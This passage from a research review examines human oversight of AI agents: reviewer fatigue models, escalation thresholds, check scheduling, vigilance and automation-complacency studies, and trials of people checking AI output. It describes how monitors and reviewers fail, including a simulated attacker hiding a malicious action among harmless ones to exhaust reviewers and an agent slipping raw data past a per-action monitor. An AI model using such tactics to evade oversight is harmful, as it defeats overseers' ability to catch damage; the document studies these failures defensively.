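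So a team that looks busy and efficient may be far too slow. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, therefore requires every rule for escalating an action to specify how long the action remains reversible. If the queue cannot produce a decision within that time, the system must refuse the action. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

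If a system refuses actions by default, a request that reviewers overlook delays work instead of allowing harm. This is worth the delay for an action like deleting a customer database. But if thousands of harmless actions also have to wait for approval, staff will push to relax the rule.

### When each review tires the reviewer

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise 70% of real cases however many alerts they read. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In this model, a monitor assigns a risk score from 0 to 100 to each action a coding agent proposes. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The more actions the monitor escalates, the less reliable that person becomes.

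Turan represents the reviewer's reliability after *ℓ* reviews as

*r*(*ℓ*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)]

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, so that it is 60% at the 45th review, and it stays at 20% from the 65th onward. A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways. Either the monitor lets it run, or the monitor escalates it and the reviewer approves it, with probability 1 − *r*(*ℓ*).

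For the dataset, Turan deliberately chose 125 difficult coding-agent actions and was the only person to label them. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. They include disguised delete commands and harmless commands that look dangerous. An AI model scored the actions that simple rules could not settle.

Turan first evaluated the monitor as if the reviewer never tired, with invented costs of 50 for letting a blocked action run, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. The cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, because the monitor could not avoid missing dangerous actions without also flagging nearly all of the safe ones. Once the simulated reviewer could tire, escalating everything was no longer the safest policy:

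| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part. Turan says that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve and that only a study of real reviewers could make it empirical. The figures for full escalation follow almost entirely from the equation. If dangerous actions arrived evenly through the day and *C* were 25, about 52% would get past the reviewer, close to the 57% in the simulation. The absolute figures also don't predict what would happen at a real company, because Turan filled the list with hard cases and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous.

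Escalating fewer actions improves safety only when the monitor is good enough at picking out the harmless ones. Reviewer fatigue alone is not sufficient. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so another review always adds some protection. If the monitor's scores were random and the dangerous actions arrived evenly, escalating everything would still be safest. A company with a poor monitor and tired reviewers cannot fix its problem by sending them fewer cases, since many of the cases it holds back will be dangerous.

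The idea of a reviewer who tires with each case comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues' *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). They trained a system to decide whether an AI or a person should classify each image, taking into account how many images the person had already handled. Their people were simulated too, but with a different accuracy curve, which rises as the person warms up and then falls, for example from 90% to 100% and then to 70%. The system did better than methods that assume constant human accuracy, as one would expect in a test where that accuracy changes.

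The results depend heavily on how low the curve can fall. If reliability in Turan's equation never fell below 70%, full escalation would let through about 22% of evenly spaced dangerous actions instead of 52%, so escalating fewer actions would help much less. In both curves, reviewers never recover during a session, although a lunch break might help. Every review also counts equally, although a reviewer who finds a real problem every ten minutes may stay more alert than one who has seen only false alarms all week. Experiments on watching for rare signals provide more direct evidence on this than either simulation.

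Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear out the reviewer. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 before the chance rose above zero. In the model, the reviewer tires regardless of the agent's intentions, so at the higher escalation rate, 50 routine commands from an honest agent would give the next dangerous command the same 40% chance.

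### How often an agent should ask

A person who uses an agent for one long task faces a smaller version of this problem. If the agent asks for confirmation after every step, the user might as well do the task alone, but if it asks only at the end, an early mistake can ruin all the later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, calculates where to place the checks so that the user finishes the task correctly in the least time.

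They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks. The participants usually confirmed whether the result was right, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work. The model adds up the expected time for each part of this cycle. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*. Then, in slightly simplified notation, the expected time to finish is

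*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end if the agent places all later checks to minimize that time. The sum covers every step *m* at which the first error could occur. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, for example, the first error falls on the third step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The computer works backwards from the last step, where there is always a check, and finds the best next check for each starting point.

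With more frequent checks, people spend more time confirming the agent's work but less time diagnosing errors and redoing steps. In simulations with checks at random steps, total time was lowest at an intermediate frequency and high when checks were very rare or very frequent. Checks should also be concentrated where the agent is likely to fail. In a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right.

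Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit came mostly from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

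This is better evidence than a simulation, but it supports a narrower claim. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully, unlike an engineer whose agent makes one serious mistake a month.

The model also assumes that a user who checks a step judges it correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those, they noticed that something was wrong but could not find where the error began, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

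A more serious limitation for safety is that the model minimises time, and every mistake in it can be redone. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, but an error at any step would cause damage worth an hour of the user's time, and a check takes 10 seconds. The expected loss at each step is 36 seconds. Even if the user notices only 70% of errors, a check prevents about 25 seconds of expected loss, so it is worth making at every step. Under the schedule that minimises time, the user would check only once, at the end, after any damage had been done. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding losses other than time to the model, and making checks mandatory for high-stakes actions.

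But checking every step would also reduce the user's attention at later checks, which is the problem Turan models. Zhou and colleagues count the seconds a check takes and ignore this effect on attention, while Turan includes the effect and ignores the time. Together, the two models support checking irreversible actions and letting the agent continue through steps that are easy to undo.

### Why a second layer may add little

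Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a human reviewer misses 30%. The share that gets past both depends on how the company arranges the two layers and whether they miss the same actions, so it can be higher than the 3% found by multiplying the two rates.

In the million-trajectory example, the reviewers see only what the monitor has flagged. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a violation the monitor misses never reaches the reviewer. The company therefore has to multiply the shares that each layer *catches*. Even with unlimited staff, it catches 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of violations and misses 37%. The reviewers are still valuable because they remove false alarms.

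For the reviewer to provide a real second chance, they must also examine actions that the monitor has passed. The share that gets through is then

*P*(monitor misses) × *P*(reviewer misses, given that the monitor missed)

The last term equals the reviewer's ordinary miss rate of 30% only if the errors are independent. Suppose the monitor blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful actions and passes the other 100 to the reviewer labelled "safe". A reviewer who ignores the label catches 70 and misses 30. If the reviewer instead accepts the label without looking in 80 cases and judges the other 20 independently, all 80 get through along with 6 of the 20, for a total of 86. Review has then cut the share of harmful actions missed from 10% to 8.6%, though the company believes it has cut it to 3%. If the reviewer always follows the label, the review catches none of the 100.

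The reviewer can miss the same harmful actions as the monitor without deferring to it, because some actions are hard for both to catch. Suppose half of the harmful actions are easy to catch and half are hard. The monitor misses none of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, while the reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 30%, and they work separately, yet 5% of harmful actions get past both instead of 3%.

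Hossain and colleagues describe an action of this kind. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. A monitor that scores one action at a time has no grounds to flag the request, and neither does a person who sees only the final request. A third reviewer with the same information would not help much.

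Hossain and colleagues tested their human reviewers and their monitor separately, so their results don't show how often both make the same errors. A company could measure this by planting harmful actions that it knows its monitor will pass, and showing the monitor's "safe" label to only half of its reviewers. If reviewers miss 30% of these actions without the label and 86% with it, they are deferring to the monitor, and hiding the label until they have decided should help. If they miss 86% either way, they have the same blind spot as the monitor, and the company needs to give them different evidence.

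## What is known about people who watch for rare problems

Turan assumed a fatigue curve, and the 70% of real cases that reviewers recognised at the hypothetical company was a figure made up for the example. Psychologists have been measuring how well people watch for rare problems since the 1940s, although their participants watched dials, flashing lights and cluttered pictures instead of agents' logs.

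### The clock test

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes how Norman Mackworth set out in 1943 to find out why British airmen kept missing German submarines on their radar screens. His experiments replaced the radar with a plain dial whose pointer jumped forward about once a second. Participants watched it for two hours and had to report when the pointer made a double jump, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals.

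*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews, reports that detection rates in Mackworth's research fell by about 10% after half an hour and declined more slowly after that. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The loss is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

The decline in Mackworth's clock test was much milder than in Turan's curve, in which a person goes from perfect judgement to catching one dangerous action in five after 40 reviews. Mackworth's participants lost some accuracy quickly, then kept most of what remained. A two-hour session can't show what happens to someone who reads alerts every day for a year, but nothing in the test suggests that a tired observer misses nearly everything.

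In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling participants how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect.

In laboratory tasks, people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when harmless events arrive faster, even though those events require no response. This remains true when experimenters add signals to keep the proportion of signals constant. Detection is even worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, apparently because people can no longer rest between them.

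### Tired eyes or a stricter standard

A person who reports fewer signals after an hour may have become worse at seeing them, may see them as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one, or may have stopped looking for part of the time. As *Beyond detection rate* argues, the detection rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to this problem in the early 1960s, uses false alarms to tell them apart. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, that real signals give more of it on average, and that the observer reports anything above a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread, then

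*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Suppose a reviewer starts the day by flagging 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. These invented figures show three ways in which the hit rate could fall to about 63%:

| What has changed | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
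| The reviewer wants stronger evidence | 63% | 1.6% | 2.5 |
| Harmful actions have become harder to tell apart | 63% | 5% | 2.0 |
| The reviewer ignores a fifth of the actions | 64% | 4% | 2.1 |

The last row looks like a mixture of the two above it, which is one reason the argument has lasted sixty years. It began with two papers in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers adopt a stricter threshold, though their experiment did not show the usual drop in detections. Mackworth and Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity declined.

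By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that people detected fewer problems over time almost entirely because they set a stricter threshold for reporting one. The exception was when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell problems from normal events, in the great majority of them.

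Thomson and colleagues suspected that the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact. Many of these tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If observers then become stricter, their hit rate falls but their false alarm rate barely can, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even when true sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, they asked people to watch for four-legged animals in a stream of words, and gave one group occasional decoys (animals without four legs). Sensitivity appeared to fall when they calculated it over all the words, but when they used only the targets and decoys, it held steady and only the threshold changed.

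Critics replied that this paper left out much of the older evidence. Klein and Feltmate agree, and call a wholesale rejection of sensitivity loss "certainly unwarranted". A newer method, which varies the strength of the signals, detected all three changes at once. When researchers applied it to another large data set, lapses of attention accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

### Is the stricter standard reasonable?

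People often begin an experiment expecting more signals than they get. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, until their rate of reporting roughly matches the real rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation of the vigilance decrement, known as probability matching. The explanation also fits the finding that people who train with frequent signals detect more of them later, whatever the later rate. On this view, much of the decrement comes from learning rather than fatigue.

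But caffeine reversed the decline in rats and reduced it in jumping spiders, which is hard to explain by expectations alone. A telephone call also shouldn't restore performance if only the observer's estimate of how common signals are has changed. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to cover all the results, which seems right.

Even where adjustment does explain the decline, matching one's reports to the frequency of signals is only sensible if all errors cost the same. To keep the expected loss as low as possible, a reviewer should flag an action when

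(probability of this evidence if harmful) / (probability of this evidence if harmless) > [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where *b* is the base rate. If one action in a thousand is harmful and both errors cost the same, the evidence must favour harm by 999 to 1. If missing a deleted database costs 10,000 times as much as a needless query, the reviewer should flag the action even when the evidence favours innocence by nearly ten to one. A reviewer who has drifted towards the first standard because nothing ever happens has learned the frequency correctly and is still making the wrong decision.

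### Rare targets in cluttered pictures

The clock test measures how detection changes over time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how rarity alone affects detection. Their participants looked for a tool in cluttered pictures, a little like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

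The alert queue at the hypothetical company had a precision of about 0.9%, so its reviewers would see real cases about as rarely as these participants did. The example assumed the same 30% miss rate. The match is a coincidence, but it makes the assumption look less arbitrary.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "nothing there" begin to end each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, thought that many of these people had seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. They ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, half of whom could press another key to reverse their previous answer:

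| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The original effect appeared again in the first group. In the second group, the differences that remained after Fleck and Mitroff counted corrections were small enough to be due to chance. Without the corrections, this group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, which suggests that its members noticed most of their mistakes just after answering, rather than simply being better searchers.

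With only ten people per group, each seeing 20 of the rarest tools, the experiment is weak evidence that rarity does no other harm. Wolfe's group had also penalised people for answering too quickly and found that they still missed many rare targets. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) used eye tracking and rapid sequences of pictures in four experiments, and traced misses to perception as well. Rarity seems to affect both how much evidence people want before they report a target and how soon they give up looking.

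Time per item probably matters a great deal. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and that a large laboratory study of radiologists found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Airport screeners get three to five seconds per bag. But later research has reported the effect in medical screening too, so experts who read slowly can still be affected.

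A target can also be very rare even when its category is fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs studied this in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from a game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players found 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Professionals may well do better, since lives can depend on their searches. Still, someone who is good at catching the usual kinds of agent misbehaviour could be poor at catching a kind that occurs once a year.

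### When the machine has usually been right

In all these experiments people searched unaided. For *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people an automated system that sometimes failed. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while the system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction it missed.

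*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The computer caught 14 of them in every block for some participants, caught 9 in every block for others, and alternated between 14 and 9 for the rest.

People whose computer alternated between good and mediocre reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose computer had constant reliability did much worse, and there was no significant difference between those whose computer missed 2 of the 16 malfunctions in each block and those whose computer missed 7. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

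These people became less attentive because the automation's reliability stayed constant, which is odd if complacency means trusting a machine that deserves it. Each constant condition had only about six people, and a larger experiment might have found that the level of reliability matters too. The experimenters warned participants that the automation was imperfect, but also told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, so some of the "complacency" was people following instructions.

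In the 1993 experiments, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not its reliability varied. This supports the reading that people who missed failures while doing several tasks did so because their attention had gone to the other tasks. An engineer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another is in much the same position as they were.

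### Why false alarms and misses do different damage

The helper in the flight simulation erred only by staying silent when there was a problem. False alarms affect people differently, and the usual explanation comes from the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer. He distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving things alone when it doesn't. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. An engineer whose monitor often raises false alarms would then be slow to open its alerts, but would have no reason to start reading the runs it didn't flag.

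Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, one of whose results they dropped. The students kept a moving ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went out of its safe range. Some students had no help, and the others had an automated alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses:

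| Alarm | Its errors in 80 trials | Students' sensitivity to failures (*d*′) | Seconds to respond to a failure it had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.91 (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Misses had roughly the effects the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge themselves and steered worse as a result, but they responded at once when the alarm sounded. False alarms did more harm than predicted. They slowed the students' responses to real alarms and also made them steer worse while the alarm was silent. Students with the alarm that gave false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm, even though their alarm never missed a failure.

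It isn't obvious why people would distrust a monitor's silence when its only errors have been false alarms. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable, or that the interruptions break their concentration. Eye movements give some support to the first idea. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's gaze as they flew simulated drones, and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

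Not every experiment has found this lopsided pattern. Some earlier drone simulations found that the two kinds of trust were largely independent, and an experiment with aerial photographs found that misses also lowered compliance a little. But the pattern also appeared in a fairer test, in which 60 students learned after every judgement whether they had been right, so that misses were as visible as false alarms. When the alarms were right 75% of the time, the students gave no measurable weight to the "no target" signal, although it was right 90% of the time. Distrusting the machine also made their judgements less accurate than if they had simply followed it.

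The most important difference between false alarms and misses at work may be that staff discover a false alarm within minutes, when someone opens it and finds nothing, but learn from a miss only if they hear about it. Laboratory feedback hides this difference. Dixon and colleagues warned their students which kind of error to expect and told them after every trial whether they had been right, and those students accepted the alarm's mistaken silence in only 5% of cases. The people in the flight simulation weren't told when they overlooked malfunctions, and they kept doing so. If a company's monitor makes both kinds of error, its staff will probably learn quickly that its alerts are unreliable, but take much longer to learn that it also misses problems, if they ever do.

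### Overridden alerts in hospitals and security centres

Hospital software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and wrong doses, and it records how they respond. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. An override can be the right decision, so figures like these alone don't prove alert fatigue, although people often quote them as proof.

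Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined whether clinicians were right to override alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of overrides to be appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert, even when override rates were similar. Clinicians overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides.

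Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary care clinicians. With each extra reminder during a visit, the odds that the clinician accepted one fell by about 30%, and clinicians were especially unlikely to accept repeated reminders for the same patient. But they did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced reminder, and a heavy workload by itself had no clear effect. This looks more like adjustment, with clinicians discounting reminders that contain nothing new, than like fatigue.

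Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's network for attacks, have a similar problem. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. The analysts complained of very high false alarm rates, but many of the alarms they meant were "benign triggers", in which the rule had correctly detected the behaviour it described but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. A better detector of the same behaviour would not remove these alarms. To recognise them, analysts need to know the organisation, for example that the finance team always moves large files at the end of the quarter. The sample is small and the findings rely on what analysts say about their own work, so the study is better evidence of why false alarms are common than of the 99% figure.

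### Target and Uber

In late 2013 attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. A staff report for the US Senate Commerce Committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), says that Target's security software raised urgent alerts as the attackers installed the malware they would use to send the data out. Target's team did not act on the alerts. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to.

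This case may not show alert fatigue, though writers on the subject often use it as their prime example. Target said at the time that its team had looked at the activity and decided it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. If so, somebody opened the alert and misjudged it, and having fewer alerts might not have changed the outcome. The Senate report relied largely on published accounts and doesn't establish how many other alerts the team was handling that week.

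In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The operator, whose job was to take over when the system failed, had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

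The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", a term from the research tradition that Parasuraman helped start. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, leaving one person to watch a system that nearly always drove correctly.

Uber also had a camera pointed at its operators and could have checked whether they were using their phones, but the board found that it rarely did. Uber did not notice the inattention of the operator who failed to see the pedestrian. A company that asks engineers to approve an agent's actions but never checks how fast they click "allow" is likewise ignoring records that could reveal inattention.

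### What carries over to agents' logs

The flight simulation probably applies best to monitoring AI agents, because its conditions match those of an engineer supervising a coding agent alongside other work: divided attention, automation that usually works and silent failures. The simulation also suggests assigning the monitoring to people with no other tasks, but their situation would then resemble the clock test. The participants who did well when the gauges were their only task worked in 30-minute sessions and saw failures far more often than a dedicated reviewer of agents would.

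Reading a log is not much like watching a pointer, and experiments with more demanding tasks have produced conflicting results. In one, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people watched as many as 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a trajectory may therefore perform steadily, but not very well, all day. Someone who approves single commands every few seconds is doing work closer to baggage screening, so the results on rare targets apply more directly to them.

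Mackworth's participants also knew what a double jump looked like. Familiarity with a target can help people keep detecting it. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which participants practised detecting targets for hundreds of trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Agents' misbehaviour has no fixed appearance that reviewers could practise detecting. A delete command that is routine in one folder can be disastrous in another, and the next serious incident may be of a kind that no reviewer has seen. Laboratory detection rates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well reviewers of agents detect problems.

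Nobody has measured human detection at the base rates that matter here. If one trajectory in 100,000 is bad, as in the hypothetical company, each participant in an experiment would have to review two million trajectories to see 20 bad ones. That would take nearly 1,700 hours at three seconds each, which is too little time to read a log. Researchers can only extrapolate from experiments with a 1% base rate, or raise the rate by planting known cases, as airports do with images of weapons. Planted cases would also give reviewers feedback, which they almost never get in their ordinary work because a reviewer who wrongly passes a harmful run usually hears nothing more about it.

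## Experiments with people who review AI output and agent actions

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice and in agents' requests, then counted how many people accepted them. These tasks resemble supervising an agent much more than watching a dial does, but most sessions are short and contain far more errors than a good agent would make.

### A wrong mark beside the right answer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people check a machine's work less carefully than a colleague's. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one mark for an exercise in their own subject. The mark was always 5 out of 10, which was wrong. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Either four were correct, which made the mark too harsh (a fair mark was 8), or only one was, which made it too lenient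 (a fair mark was 2). The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had.

When the mark was too low, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who believed it came from an AI. Adjusting for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics widened this difference to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap comes from the adjusted difference, while the unadjusted averages differ by 14%.

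When the mark was too high, the label made no measurable difference. The interval, −0.63 to 0.41, is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although a combined analysis did find that the two cases differed.

A teacher who left the wrong mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. So even when the mark was attributed to a colleague and the right answers were on the screen, teachers corrected only about half of the error in the harsh version and a third in the lenient one. Some of the remaining error may reflect disagreement, since a teacher can think that a weak exercise deserves more than 2. Still, the AI label accounts for a small part of what the teachers left uncorrected.

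Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to perceived competence. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Teachers rated the grader only after they had chosen a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred because it seemed more able. The article emphasizes the finding that younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most, but some of the intervals for these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

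### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to find the right answer themselves, unlike the teachers, who had it in front of them. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had answered all the questions and got 25% of them wrong. Participants knew that it was usually right but not always. They stated their confidence before seeing its answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research.

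Participants' own research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The research had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But after about 16 hours of research each, participants were 73–74% accurate, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer without checking.

Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.19). When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

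One could defend the participants by saying that a search which turns up nothing against an answer is evidence for it. That is true of a single search, but it doesn't explain the average. Suppose searches find no contradiction for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), and finding a contradiction divides them by four (0.1/0.4). Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds. On that scale, a person who applied these numbers correctly would change their confidence in a wrong answer by an average of

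0.6 × ln(1.5) − 0.4 × ln(4) ≈ −0.31

The average is negative whenever the percentages differ between right and wrong answers and the person knows them. A rise across the wrong answers therefore suggests that people misread what they found. They may have given too much weight to finding nothing, or failed to recognise a contradiction. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. However, the model got only 12 questions wrong, and some of those may have been unusually misleading.

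People can also defer too little. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people chatted freely with a weaker model before answering four questions each. The model alone got 75% right. The half of the participants who only chatted with it got 69% (*p* = 0.003), so they would have done better to accept its answers. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers and got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score (*p* = 0.37).

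Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't ask the model anything, and worse as conversations got longer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises scores without the person checking the model's answers, and it stops working as oversight once the model is more accurate than the person on every topic.

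### Doctors given flawed advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to test whether physicians' expert knowledge helps them catch errors in AI output. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participating physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions for some of the cases, while the other group received suggestions without errors.

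The group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, it scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%, and 18.3 points lower on the doctor's first-choice diagnosis. These figures are second-hand, and with 44 doctors the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

AI-Rx wrongly attributes the loss to "AI exposure". Both groups had access to AI, and the trial compared bad advice with good advice. If doctors would have scored 80% by themselves, bad advice lowered their scores by about 9 points, and the other 5 points of the gap came from good advice helping the other group. If they would have scored 71% by themselves, bad advice did not lower their scores, and the whole gap came from good advice. Telling which is closer to the truth would require a third group without AI.

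The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another study, in which 223 health professionals did a simulated diagnosis task. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did much better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

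### Approving an agent's actions

An AI that only gives advice leaves the action to a person, but an agent acts unless somebody stops it, so the reviewer has to notice a problem in time.

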